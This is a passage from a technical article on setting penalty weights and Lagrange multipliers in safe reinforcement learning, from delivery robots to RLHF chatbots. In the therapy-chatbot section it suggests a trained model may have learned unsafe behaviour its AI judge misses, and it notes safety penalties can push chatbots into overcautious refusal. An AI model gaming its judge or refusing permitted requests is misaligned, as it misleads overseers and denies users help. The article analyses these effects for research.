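Prices must be set carefully, however. If the reward deducts for both collisions and repair costs, it counts the damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues want the total to cover everyone the car affects, which requires pricing losses that don't appear in the company's accounts. A total can also hide who bears the loss. On route 2, the company earns an extra $2.00 per trip while people on the street face eight times the risk of a crash. A pedestrian may reasonably want a limit on that risk, whatever the total.

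Even a correct price for a death may be a poor training signal, because a penalty of $11.6 million that almost never occurs would make training very noisy. Knox and colleagues advise defining the true reward separately from any extra rewards that help the agent learn, and reporting the agent's results on both. The domain expert can then set the price without worrying about the algorithm, and the engineer can adjust the training rewards without changing that price.

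## Can an algorithm find the weight from a stated safety limit?

A designer who knows how much reward is worth giving up to avoid a crash can use that amount as the weight. If the designer has only a limit, such as crashes on at most 2% of trips, an algorithm can search for the weight. The usual method, dual ascent, automates the guess-and-retrain procedure that Brooks and Geoffrion drew from Everett's paper. It requires a way to train the robot and count its crashes, but not a map of the available routes.

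### Dual ascent on the five routes

Each round has three steps:

1. Train the robot on its task reward minus λ times its cost. For the delivery robot, the cost is the failure probability.
2. Run the trained robot and measure how far its failure probability lies above the limit.
3. Multiply this excess by a step size η and add the result to λ. If the robot was safer than the limit requires, the excess is negative and λ falls, though never below zero.

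Calvo-Fullana and colleagues apply the same rule to an agent that has finished training. In dual ascent, more training follows every change in λ. With a limit of 2%, a step size of 500 and λ starting at 0, the first ten rounds go like this:

| Round | λ | Route | Failure probability | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% | +40 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 4% | +10 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 | 4% | +10 |
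| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0.5% | −7.5 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 2 | 4% | +10 |
| 6 | 62.5 | 4 | 0.5% | −7.5 |
| 7 | 55 | 2 | 4% | +10 |
| 8 | 65 | 4 | 0.5% | −7.5 |
| 9 | 57.5 | 4 | 0.5% | −7.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 2 | 4% | +10 |

After round 10, λ is back at 60, its value in round 4, so rounds 4 to 10 repeat forever. Three of these seven rounds use route 2 and four use route 4, so the crash rate averages exactly 2% over a full cycle.

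The overall average takes longer to get there because of the first three rounds. Every round adds η times its excess to λ, so as long as λ never hits zero,

average excess over K rounds = (λ now − λ at the start) / (η × K)

After 10 rounds this is 60 / (500 × 10), or 1.2 percentage points, and the average crash rate is 3.2%. After 100 rounds the average is about 2.1%.

But the company wants one robot, and none of the robots in the table crashes on exactly 2% of trips. Stopping training after round 10 gives route 2, with twice the permitted crash rate, while stopping after round 9 gives route 4, with a quarter of the permitted rate. The best policy is a mixed one, which dual ascent produces only as an average over rounds. A cautious designer would keep the latest robot that measured below the limit, which earns 7 points, compared with 7.86 for the best mix.

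The step size determines how quickly λ gets to the right region and how far it swings once there:

| Step size η | Rounds before the robot first takes route 4 | Range of λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 223 | 57.0 to 57.3 |
| 500 | 3 | 50 to 65 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0 to 400 |

At η = 5,000, λ drops to zero once every 11 rounds, and each time the robot goes back to route 1 and its 10% crash rate. At η = 10, the swings are tiny, but the method needs 223 full training runs. Spoor and colleagues needed 23 core-hours for each run, and at that rate 223 runs would take more than 5,000 core-hours.

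### What the convergence theorem promises

In the duality argument, each λ gave a ceiling d(λ) on the reward that a policy within the limit can earn. The slope of d at λ is the limit minus the failure probability of the best policy at that λ. At λ = 50 the robot crashes on 4% of trips, so the slope is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 and raising λ slightly lowers the ceiling. Dual ascent moves λ towards the value with the lowest ceiling, so Paternain and colleagues call their version "dual descent".

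Their Theorem 5 says how close it gets. It assumes that:

- Task rewards are bounded, and some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- The network can imitate any policy closely.
- At every λ, training finds a policy whose penalised score is within β points of the best.

The algorithm in the theorem also uses the true amount of unsafe behaviour, not an estimate from test runs. Under these conditions, for any tolerance ε the designer picks, dual ascent needs at most

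(λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηε)

rounds to reach a ceiling that exceeds the best attainable return by no more than

ηB/2 + β + ε

λ₀ is the starting multiplier, λ* is the best one, and B is the square of how far an agent can stray from its limit. The ceiling can also end up slightly too low if the network can't represent every policy.

For the delivery robot, λ* is 57.1 and the largest deviation is the 8 percentage points of route 1. With perfect training (β = 0) and a tolerance of 0.1 points, the theorem gives:

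| Step size η | Rounds needed, at most | Ceiling above 7.86 by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,630 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 33 | 1.7 |

The theorem as printed squares only the amount by which an agent can be safer than required, which is 2 percentage points here. The standard proof of such a result needs the largest deviation in either direction, so the table uses 8 percentage points.

The third assumption is the hardest to check, because a designer cannot measure β without knowing the best policy. Paternain and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because reinforcement learning algorithms perform well in practice.

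The theorem bounds the ceiling but not the crash rate, so the robot can exceed the crash limit even with a perfect β. At λ = 50, the ceiling is 8.00, only 0.14 above the lowest possible ceiling, but the robot crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

Hardly anyone trains to completion before each change in λ, because of the cost. In their navigation test, Paternain and colleagues used a second algorithm that simulates one run, adjusts the policy a little, adjusts λ a little and repeats. They think this shortcut may explain why their final policy was safer than they had asked for. The theory behind it requires the policy to change much faster than λ, though their step sizes were 0.1 for the policy and 0.05 for λ. (The printed pseudocode for this algorithm also has a plus sign in the multiplier update where the derivation has a minus. A programmer who copied it would raise the safety bonus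 whenever the agent was already safer than required.)

### Why the multiplier overshoots

Reward constrained policy optimisation, which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2018, uses the same shortcut with actor-critic methods, where one network picks actions and another predicts the return. It subtracts the penalty from the reward, so a single network predicts the penalised return. Its convergence proof also requires λ to change slowly. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

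A faster λ makes the cost oscillate around the limit. λ adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. The penalty is therefore heaviest just as the cost reaches the limit, and it pushes the cost far below. λ then falls until the cost rises above the limit again, and the cycle repeats. Platt and Barr described such oscillations in 1988, in work on neural networks with constraints.

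Stooke and colleagues recognised the update as integral control, one of the three parts of the PID controllers that engineers use in thermostats and motors. Their method, published in 2020, adds the other two:

λ = K_P × excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost

and sets λ to zero if the total is negative. The proportional term, with gain K_P, responds to the current excess. The derivative term, with gain K_D, responds only when the cost is rising, so it can act before the agent reaches the limit.

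Take a cost limit of 25, K_I = 0.1 and no derivative term. For an invented sequence of costs, the two rules give:

| Measured cost | λ with K_P = 0 | λ with K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| 40 | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| 35 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 0 |

The proportional term penalises the agent heavily at first, then less as the cost falls. By the last row it has removed the penalty, while the plain rule still penalises an agent that is well within its limit.

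The tests used OpenAI's Safety Gym, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged walker with 12 joints. Plain updates oscillated or overshot in most tasks. Raising K_I alone eventually removed the oscillations but also lowered the return, because λ swung between extremes and left the agent little chance to learn the task. With a proportional term, the four-legged robot stayed close to its limit and kept a high return over a wide range of K_I.

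Stooke and colleagues set the gains by hand, which they present as evidence that tuning is easy. But if every reward becomes ten times larger, the starting multiplier and all three gains must also become ten times larger to produce the same training. To correct for this, they measure how strongly the reward and the cost each affect the network's parameters, then rescale the cost's effect to match the reward's. In the test they report in most detail, training then looked nearly the same when they divided or multiplied the rewards by ten.

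### A limit that tightens gradually

PID gains that work in one task may still cause oscillation in another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything that affects the cost, from noise to changes in the policy, as a single disturbance, estimates that disturbance from the measured costs, and adjusts λ to cancel it.

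Their method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls to the limit at a speed c_r. Suppose an untrained agent has a steady cost of 125 and the limit is 25. With c_r = 0.1, the target is still about 99 after 10 units of time and about 29 after 50. This avoids an abrupt correction at the start, but the target is above the limit for a while by design.

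The new settings are c_r and two control gains, k_ap and k_ad. The observer gain controls how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts, and the algorithm calculates a minimum for it from the measured costs. Once the target stops moving, the update formula has the same three terms as PID control, so the method differs from PID control in its moving target and automatic observer gain. In one task, Zhang and colleagues measured a violation rate of 33% for the full method and 79% for PID control. Removing the moving target raised the full method's rate to 65%, and removing the observer gain raised it to 54%.

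They combined each multiplier rule with four standard training algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. The table gives the violation rate during training:

| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
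| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but its best rate is still 29%, and in two rows the improvement is smaller than the variation between runs.

The value of k_ap matters a great deal. In one task, the agent was in violation for 70% of training with k_ap at 1, and for 20% with k_ap at 0.01. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust to its settings because every value they tried beat the older rules, but a designer who didn't compare values could easily end up with the 70% rate.

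### Calculating the multiplier afresh

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different weakness. For a single trained policy, the λ that gives the lowest ceiling is zero if the policy's cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if its cost is above. With a limit of 25, a change in cost from 24.9 to 25.1 therefore moves this λ from zero to the maximum. Ordinary updates take small steps towards whichever extreme currently applies.

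Their method drops the running total and calculates λ from the latest batch of episodes:

λ = β × (c + m − limit), kept between 0 and λ_max

Here c is the average cost, and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. The setting τ controls how much more. (This β is unrelated to the training error in Theorem 5.) Because m depends on λ, a short numerical search finds the value of λ that fits. The search replaces the step size, and on one task it added about 1.5% to the computing time.

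If all episodes have the same cost, m equals c. With a limit of 25 and the default settings, β = 0.1 and λ_max = 10, the formula then gives:

| Cost of every episode | λ |
|---|---|
| 12.5 or less | 0 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 7.5 |
| 62.5 or more | 10 |

The penalty starts at half the limit and grows smoothly, so it can slow a rising cost before the agent breaks the limit.

In tests with a speed limit on simulated walking robots, the share of training updates above the cost limit fell from 38.7% with a plain multiplier to 6.7% for the Ant robot, and from 41.7% to 13.0% for Walker2d. A steadier multiplier can't be the reason, because λ moved about ten times as much per update as it did with the plain multiplier. On HASARD, a benchmark where the agent sees only first-person images, only this method kept its average cost within budget in all 18 settings, although Yu and colleagues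 compared their new runs with archived runs of the other methods.

Without a running total, however, the cost may not settle at the limit. Suppose a task needs a weight of 5 to hold the cost at 25. The table gives a weight of only 2.5 at that cost, so the cost will settle above 25. Setting β to 5/25 = 0.2 would fix this, and Yu and colleagues prove that a matching β gives the exact solution under their assumptions. But choosing that β requires knowing the best multiplier, which the designer wanted the algorithm to find. Their other bounds show the same trade-off as an ordinary weight, since a larger β reduces the guaranteed maximum violation but increases the possible loss of reward.

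In practice, the choice of β can matter little. On the Ant task, every tested β from 0.1 upwards kept the average cost below 25, and the return varied by less than 4%. The cap on λ needs more care. The delivery robot needs λ = 57.1, so with a cap of 10 it would stay on route 1 whatever the safety limit.

### A multiplier for every state

Using one λ for a whole task applies the same penalty everywhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes an agent too cautious where there is little danger and not careful enough near hazards. They want a safety limit for every state, each with its own λ. A robot's surroundings have infinitely many states, so a neural network has to produce these values.

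Earlier multiplier networks oscillated even more than single multipliers. When the network raises the penalty beside a hazard, it tends to raise it in similar but safe states too. The network may also forget the penalty once the agent avoids the hazard, just as a value network can forget what is dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which responds at once while the multiplier catches up. And they train the multiplier network towards an explicit target:

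target λ(x) = λ(x) + ρ × F(x), or zero if that is negative

F(x) is the predicted number of future unsafe steps from state x, with later steps discounted, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. If λ is 2 in some state, ρ is 10 and F is 0.3, the target is 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5. The designer has to choose ρ's starting value, its maximum, the factor by which it grows when violations remain high, and the number of policy updates between multiplier updates.

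In this version, the limit on F is zero in every state. A predicted number of unsafe steps can't be negative, so apart from prediction errors, the target never falls below the current multiplier. The penalty rises until violations stop and then stays there. A company that accepts crashes on 1% of trips can't set that rate as the limit.

The paper includes a convergence proof and reports better safety and returns than competing methods. The proof assumes that the expected return is concave in the policy and that the violation is convex in it, which rarely holds for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also criticise PID control for adding settings without a theoretical guarantee, but their own method adds at least as many settings.

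### What the designer still has to choose

All these methods require the designer to choose a limit and define the cost it applies to. A common limit in Safety Gym is an average cost of 25 per episode for touching hazards, which a robot can meet even if it touches hazards in every episode. A designer who cares about accident-free episodes has to limit the share of episodes with an accident instead.

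The starting multiplier mainly affects behavior during training. Starting from λ = 0, the delivery robot has crash rates of 10%, 4% and 4% in its first three rounds. Starting from λ = 1,000, with the same step size of 500, it takes route 5 for about 40 rounds and route 4 for about 73 more before it tries route 2. Its crash rate never exceeds 0.5% in those rounds, but it also earns little, and a real robot with so large a penalty might learn to stay in the depot. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier theory offers little guidance on where to start. They suggest 1 as the natural value once the cost is rescaled, but used 0 in their own tests.

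### Crashes during training

An algorithm that corrects λ after measuring an excess can't prevent that excess. If the delivery robot trained on real streets, ten rounds of 1,000 trips each would produce about 320 crashes, but a 2% limit allows only 200.

Stooke and colleagues therefore score their methods on the total violation over all of training. The newer controllers reduce that total considerably, but with Yu and colleagues' method, 6.7% of updates, or about one in fifteen, still left the agent above its limit. Training in a simulator avoids the harm, provided the simulator resembles real streets.

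Poor cost estimates make the early rounds worse. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that learn to predict costs. λ usually starts small. If the first predictions are too low, λ stays small and the agent keeps choosing actions with high reward and high cost. Cheng and colleagues add a squared penalty much like the one for multiplier networks. This penalty's strength must also be tuned.

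### How many safe trips show that a robot is safe?

Dual ascent relies on a measured failure probability, and rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose a robot completes n trips without a crash. If its true failure probability is p and the trips are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

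(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. A perfect record supports only these claims:

| Trips without a crash | Failure probability is at most |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Paternain and colleagues tested their 99.9% requirement with 500 runs. Even if none had failed, the test would show only that the failure probability is below 0.6%, six times the 0.1% limit. To show that they met the limit, they would have needed about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,740 with one failure.

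A robot that is well within the limit can also fail such a test. For a limit of 2%, the designer needs 149 trips without a crash. A robot on route 4 has a quarter of the permitted crash rate, but it would complete 149 trips without a crash less than half the time.

The bound also assumes that the designer tests only one robot. Dual ascent produces a new candidate every round, and a designer may keep whichever one has no crashes in its test trips. If 20 robots all have a failure probability of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of completing n trips without a crash, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. A robot chosen this way therefore needs a new set of test trips.

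Rare failures make the multiplier λ erratic. If the limit is 0.1% and the robot crashes on exactly 0.1% of trips, about 90% of 100-trip batches contain no crash, and λ falls by 0.001η after each of these. After a batch with one crash, the measured rate is 1% and λ rises by 0.009η. These changes cancel out on average, but λ falls after most batches, and the robot becomes slightly less careful each time. Larger batches or a smaller step size reduce the problem but make training take longer.

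### When the streets change

A test result applies only to the conditions tested. Most designers stop updating both the policy and λ once the robot is deployed. If a school then opens on route 4 and the crash probability there rises from 0.5% to 3%, the robot will keep taking route 4 and exceeding its 2% limit until somebody checks the crash rate.

If the company resumed dual ascent with λ at 60, the robot would at first crash more often. Route 4 now scores 7 − 1.8 = 5.2 and route 2 still scores 6.6, so the robot would switch to route 2 and crash on 4% of trips. Two rounds later, λ would be 80 and the robot would switch to route 3, which scores 5.9 against 5.8 for route 2. A fixed weight can make route 3 the highest-scoring route now that route 4 is more dangerous. Route 3's crash rate is exactly the 2% limit, so the excess over the limit is zero and λ would stay at 80.

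## Does the same difficulty arise in training language models?

A chatbot's language model is also a policy. Its state is the conversation so far, its actions are the words it adds, and an episode can be one answer or a whole conversation. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. Developers usually also lower the score of answers that drift too far from the original model's.

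The standard formula turns a difference in score into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. To discourage harmful answers, a developer can have a second model judge harm and subtract the result:

combined score = helpfulness − w × harm

Here too, the weight is an exchange rate, but between the scores of two models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. If the harm score is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, a weight of 2 means that one harmful answer cancels a two-point lead in helpfulness. An answer with that lead is one that 88% of people prefer. Few people could tell whether 2 is the right weight. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model meant to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, although nobody specified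 that trade-off.

### A therapy chatbot and four penalties

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a therapy chatbot with such a score. They started from Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and had it talk to patients simulated by another model. A third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each ten-turn conversation. It rated nine skills of cognitive behavioural therapy, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, and checked for four kinds of unsafe behaviour: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or trouble coping with daily life. The reward was

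sum of the nine skill scores (each from 0 to 1) − λ × number of kinds of unsafe behaviour

The researchers set λ by hand and kept it fixed during training. They tried 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The two largest values often made training unstable, so they chose 0.1. The table gives the judge's results, with 20 test conversations per model:

| Model | Average skill score | Unsafe behaviour, average of the four kinds | Failure to address a crisis |
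|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 38% | 60% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 0.53 | 43% | 70% |
| Trained with λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 13% | 10% |

Without a penalty, the chatbot became a more skilful therapist but no safer. With a penalty of 0.1, it failed to address a crisis in 2 of 20 conversations, compared with 14 without the penalty, a difference too large to be explained by chance. It also scored higher on skill with the penalty. Adding a penalty cannot raise the task score of an optimal policy, so either training without the penalty fell short of the best policy or the difference in skill is noise.

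Nobody could have predicted these rates from the penalty weight of 0.1. The judge rates each skill from 0 to 6, and a one-point improvement in one skill adds 0.167 to the reward, so slightly better homework more than offsets the penalty for ignoring a crisis. Yet 0.1 was enough to make such failures rare, and 0.2 already caused problems. The best value may lie below 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.2, but the researchers didn't test those ranges. They estimate that their main training run cost about $700, most of it for the judge, so a finer search would have been affordable.

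### The weight multiplies the judge's mistakes

A judge of conversations often makes mistakes, unlike a collision sensor, which is rarely wrong. Huang and colleagues compared their judge's safety flags with the labels of trained therapists on 97 conversations. The judge flagged 61 of the 71 cases of unsafe behaviour that the therapists found, but it also raised 68 false alarms.

False alarms weaken the penalty. The chatbot loses λ for a flag, whether or not the flag is correct, so it gains from behaving safely only to the extent that doing so makes a flag less likely:

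effective penalty = λ × (share of unsafe conversations flagged − share of safe conversations flagged)

For λ = 0.1, the judge's error rates give:

| Failure to address | Unsafe conversations flagged | Safe conversations flagged | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a crisis | 21 of 26 (81%) | 31 of 71 (44%) | 0.037 |
| abuse | 2 of 2 (100%) | 5 of 95 (5%) | 0.095 |
| trouble coping with daily life | 38 of 43 (88%) | 32 of 54 (59%) | 0.029 |

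The researchers set the same penalty for all three failures, but the effective penalty for ignoring abuse is more than twice the penalty for ignoring a crisis. The figure for abuse is based on only two cases, and the calculation assumes that the judge makes the same errors during training. A developer could raise λ to compensate, but that would also increase the penalty for every false alarm.

Huang and colleagues defend the false alarms by arguing that missing a real danger is worse than flagging a harmless conversation. That is a good reason when a person reviews the flags. In training, nobody reviews them, and each false alarm trains the chatbot to avoid something it did well.

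Training can also improve a chatbot's ratings from its judge more than it improves the chatbot's safety. In the untrained chatbot, the judge and therapists who didn't know which model they were rating both found unsafe behaviour at an average rate of 38%. In the trained chatbot, the therapists found 20% and the judge 13%, whereas on the earlier conversations the judge had flagged unsafe behaviour more often than the therapists. This would be consistent with the chatbot having learned unsafe behaviour that this judge misses, but the gap is only six of 80 labels, from 20 conversations rated for four kinds of behaviour.

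### How GRPO changes the weight

The researchers trained the chatbot with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary, keeps the advantages at a similar size across prompts.

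Suppose a model writes four answers with helpfulness scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the most helpful one, D, is harmful. The advantages depend on the weight as follows:

| Weight | A (helpfulness 2) | B (4) | C (6) | D (8, harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 4 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −1.73 |

Raising the weight from 8 to 100 makes the deduction more than twelve times as large, but D's advantage falls only from −1.34 to −1.73, the lowest value possible in a group of four. The change affects the safe answers much more. At a weight of 100, the algorithm reinforces the least helpful safe answer almost as strongly as the most helpful one, so the model learns very little about helpfulness from this prompt.

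Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for this effect. After normalisation, each term has an effective weight of

its original weight × its own standard deviation / standard deviation of the combined scores

In the example, the effective weight of harm is 1.55 at w = 8 and only 1.04 at w = 100. The effective weight of helpfulness falls from 1 to 0.05, although the developer never changed the weight assigned to it.

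A very small weight can also have the same effect as a large one. If all four answers are equally helpful and one is harmful, the harmful answer gets −1.73 and the others get 0.58, whether the weight is 0.1 or 100. This may help explain why a penalty of 0.1 had such a strong effect on the therapy chatbot, which also trained on groups of four. A harmless answer that the judge flags by mistake is penalized just as much. The penalty has no effect at any weight if the judge flags all four answers or none of them.

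The model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so these differences affect the overall balance between helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 4, a harmful answer's advantage is one unit lower than that of an equally helpful safe answer if the group's standard deviation is 4, and four units lower if the standard deviation is 1. The weight still determines how answers rank within each group, but it no longer determines how strongly a harmful answer to one prompt counts against a helpful answer to another.

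The formula also casts doubt on one explanation Huang and colleagues give for the instability at larger penalties, which is that these penalties often made the total reward negative early in training. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so whether the rewards are negative makes no difference. The untrained chatbot's skill scores also add up to about 1.4, and it showed an average of 1.5 kinds of unsafe behaviour per conversation, so with λ = 0.2 its average reward would have been about 1.1, well above zero. Noise from false alarms is another possible cause, because at λ = 1.0 one false alarm cancels a perfect score in one skill.

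*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports that a higher penalty weight didn't always make an agent meet its constraint more often. The agent was trained on a control task with a variant of GRPO, using five weights from 100 to 1,000. The researchers used only one random seed for this sweep, so some of this inconsistency may be chance.

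### Normalising each term separately

One remedy is to normalise helpfulness and harm separately within each group before combining them with the weights. *Two is better than one* (2026) explains that when the terms are combined first, as is usual, each term's influence scales with its standard deviation. Harm flags vary little when harm is rare, so the harm term loses influence. In the group of four, the standard deviation is 0.43 for the harm flags and 2.24 for helpfulness.

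*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, makes a different argument for the remedy. It proves that GRPO can't distinguish between answers with the same weighted sum. This happens at a weight of 4, where B (a moderately helpful safe answer) and D (a very helpful harmful one) both get an advantage of 0. The paper treats this as lost information, but it isn't obviously a flaw, because B and D are equally good if 4 points is the right penalty for a harmful answer.

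Separate normalisation also changes the penalty for harm relative to helpfulness. With equal weights on the two normalised terms, the penalty for a harmful answer in the group of four is equivalent to losing 2.24 / 0.43 ≈ 5.2 points of helpfulness. If only one answer in a group of 16 were harmful and helpfulness varied as before, the penalty would be equivalent to about 9.2 points. A developer may like a larger penalty for rarer harm, but its size would depend on the group as well as the weight. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, and they rely on experiments to show that it works better.

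Their largest test used a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan the path of a car in difficult traffic scenes. They wanted the car to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay on the drivable area and travel in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. They compared fixed weights with multipliers that the algorithm adjusted during training. The fixed weights were 0.8 for staying on the drivable area, 0.1 for avoiding collisions, 0.05 for direction, and 0.05 for the other goals, including progress and comfort. These are the results on real scenes:

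| Training | No collision at fault | On the drivable area | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Fixed weights, combined first | 88.7% | 64.3% | 88.7% |
| Fixed weights, normalised separately | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% |
| Adjusted multipliers, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| Adjusted multipliers, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| Adjusted multipliers, no comparison within groups | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% |

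Although staying on the drivable area carried 80% of the total weight, the car left it more often after training than before. Ties may explain this. If all the paths in a group stay on the drivable area, or all leave it, that term has no effect on the update. The terms that still vary, such as progress, then produce a full-sized update, even though progress has a weight of only 0.05. Normalising each term separately keeps progress at 0.05 in such groups, and the car did much better with this method, though still slightly worse than the starting model.

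Adjusting the multipliers helped more than changing the order of normalisation, but no method reached all three targets. The method in the last row, which trains a second network to predict returns instead of comparing paths within a group, came closest to two of them. Girgis and colleagues also tested a grid world and school mathematics problems, but not harmful answers in conversations, so it is still unclear how much separate normalisation would help there. *SafeDojo* (2026) combines separate normalisation with an adjusted multiplier for robots.

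### When one goal is much easier than the other

Even with separate normalisation, changing a weight may have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within the limit. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

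With a weight of 0.75 or 0.5 on the length reward, the share of overlong answers to a set of competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, whichever way Liu and colleagues normalised the rewards. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. The researchers think the model optimised the length reward almost regardless of its weight because short answers were much easier to learn than correct ones. Refusing may be a similarly easy way for a chatbot to avoid harm, which is one reason a safety penalty can make it overcautious.

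They had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. With separate normalisation, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect under this rule.

The equivalent for safety would be to give points for helpfulness only when an answer is safe. No amount of helpfulness could then make up for harm, and the developer wouldn't need a penalty weight. But when Girgis and colleagues tried this kind of rule on their driving task, with a score that dropped to zero after any serious violation, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. They blame the loss of information after a violation, when nothing else the car does affects its score. In GRPO, the model would learn nothing from a group of answers that were all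 unsafe, because they would all score zero.

### A learned multiplier in Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), published before GRPO became common, Dai, Pan and colleagues tried to replace the hand-set weight with a limit. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, so that nobody had to decide whether a detailed answer to a dangerous question was better than a refusal. Raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

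The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the safety judgements. The cost model learned which of two answers was more harmful and whether each was harmful at all, giving positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to harmless ones. During training, the algorithm adjusted the multiplier on the cost by dual ascent.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, according to human raters. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new ratings in every round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had led to harmful answers.

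A separate experiment compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights, using GPT-4 as the judge:

| Fixed weight | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | helpfulness improved at the expense of safety |
| 1 and 2 | better balanced, but worse than the learned multiplier |
| 5, 10 and 100 | safety improved at the expense of helpfulness |

The useful weights were again in a narrow range, where the researchers tried only two values. An untested fixed weight between 0.5 and 5 might have come closer to the learned multiplier.

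This method limits the average cost of a model's answers, not the share of answers that are harmful. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule for every answer. Suppose a model gives three harmful answers, each with a cost of 1, for every harmless answer with a cost of −3. Its average cost is zero, although 75% of its answers are harmful. The researchers added an adjustable number, d, to the average cost to control how often harmful answers occur. A developer who wants at most 1% harmful answers still has to find the right d by trial and error.

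The cost model makes mistakes too. It classified about 96% of test answers correctly as harmful or harmless in the first round, but only 85% to 86% in the next two. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier can't correct these errors, because it measures safety with the same cost model.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also process images. It divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, so helpfulness and cost each count for half when λ = 1, and cost counts for 90% when λ = 9. Its update rule multiplies each change in ln λ by the current λ, so λ adjusts slowly when it is small. With a step size of 0.1 and an average cost one point above the limit, λ grows by about 10.5% per update when it is 1, but by 1% when it is 0.1.

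### Fixed penalties with a guarantee

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) returned to a fixed weight λ but applied it only to the part of the average cost above the limit, like the penalty that kept the delivery robot on route 4. They proved that the best model exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the helpfulness reward. This result resembles the earlier bound on the failure probability.

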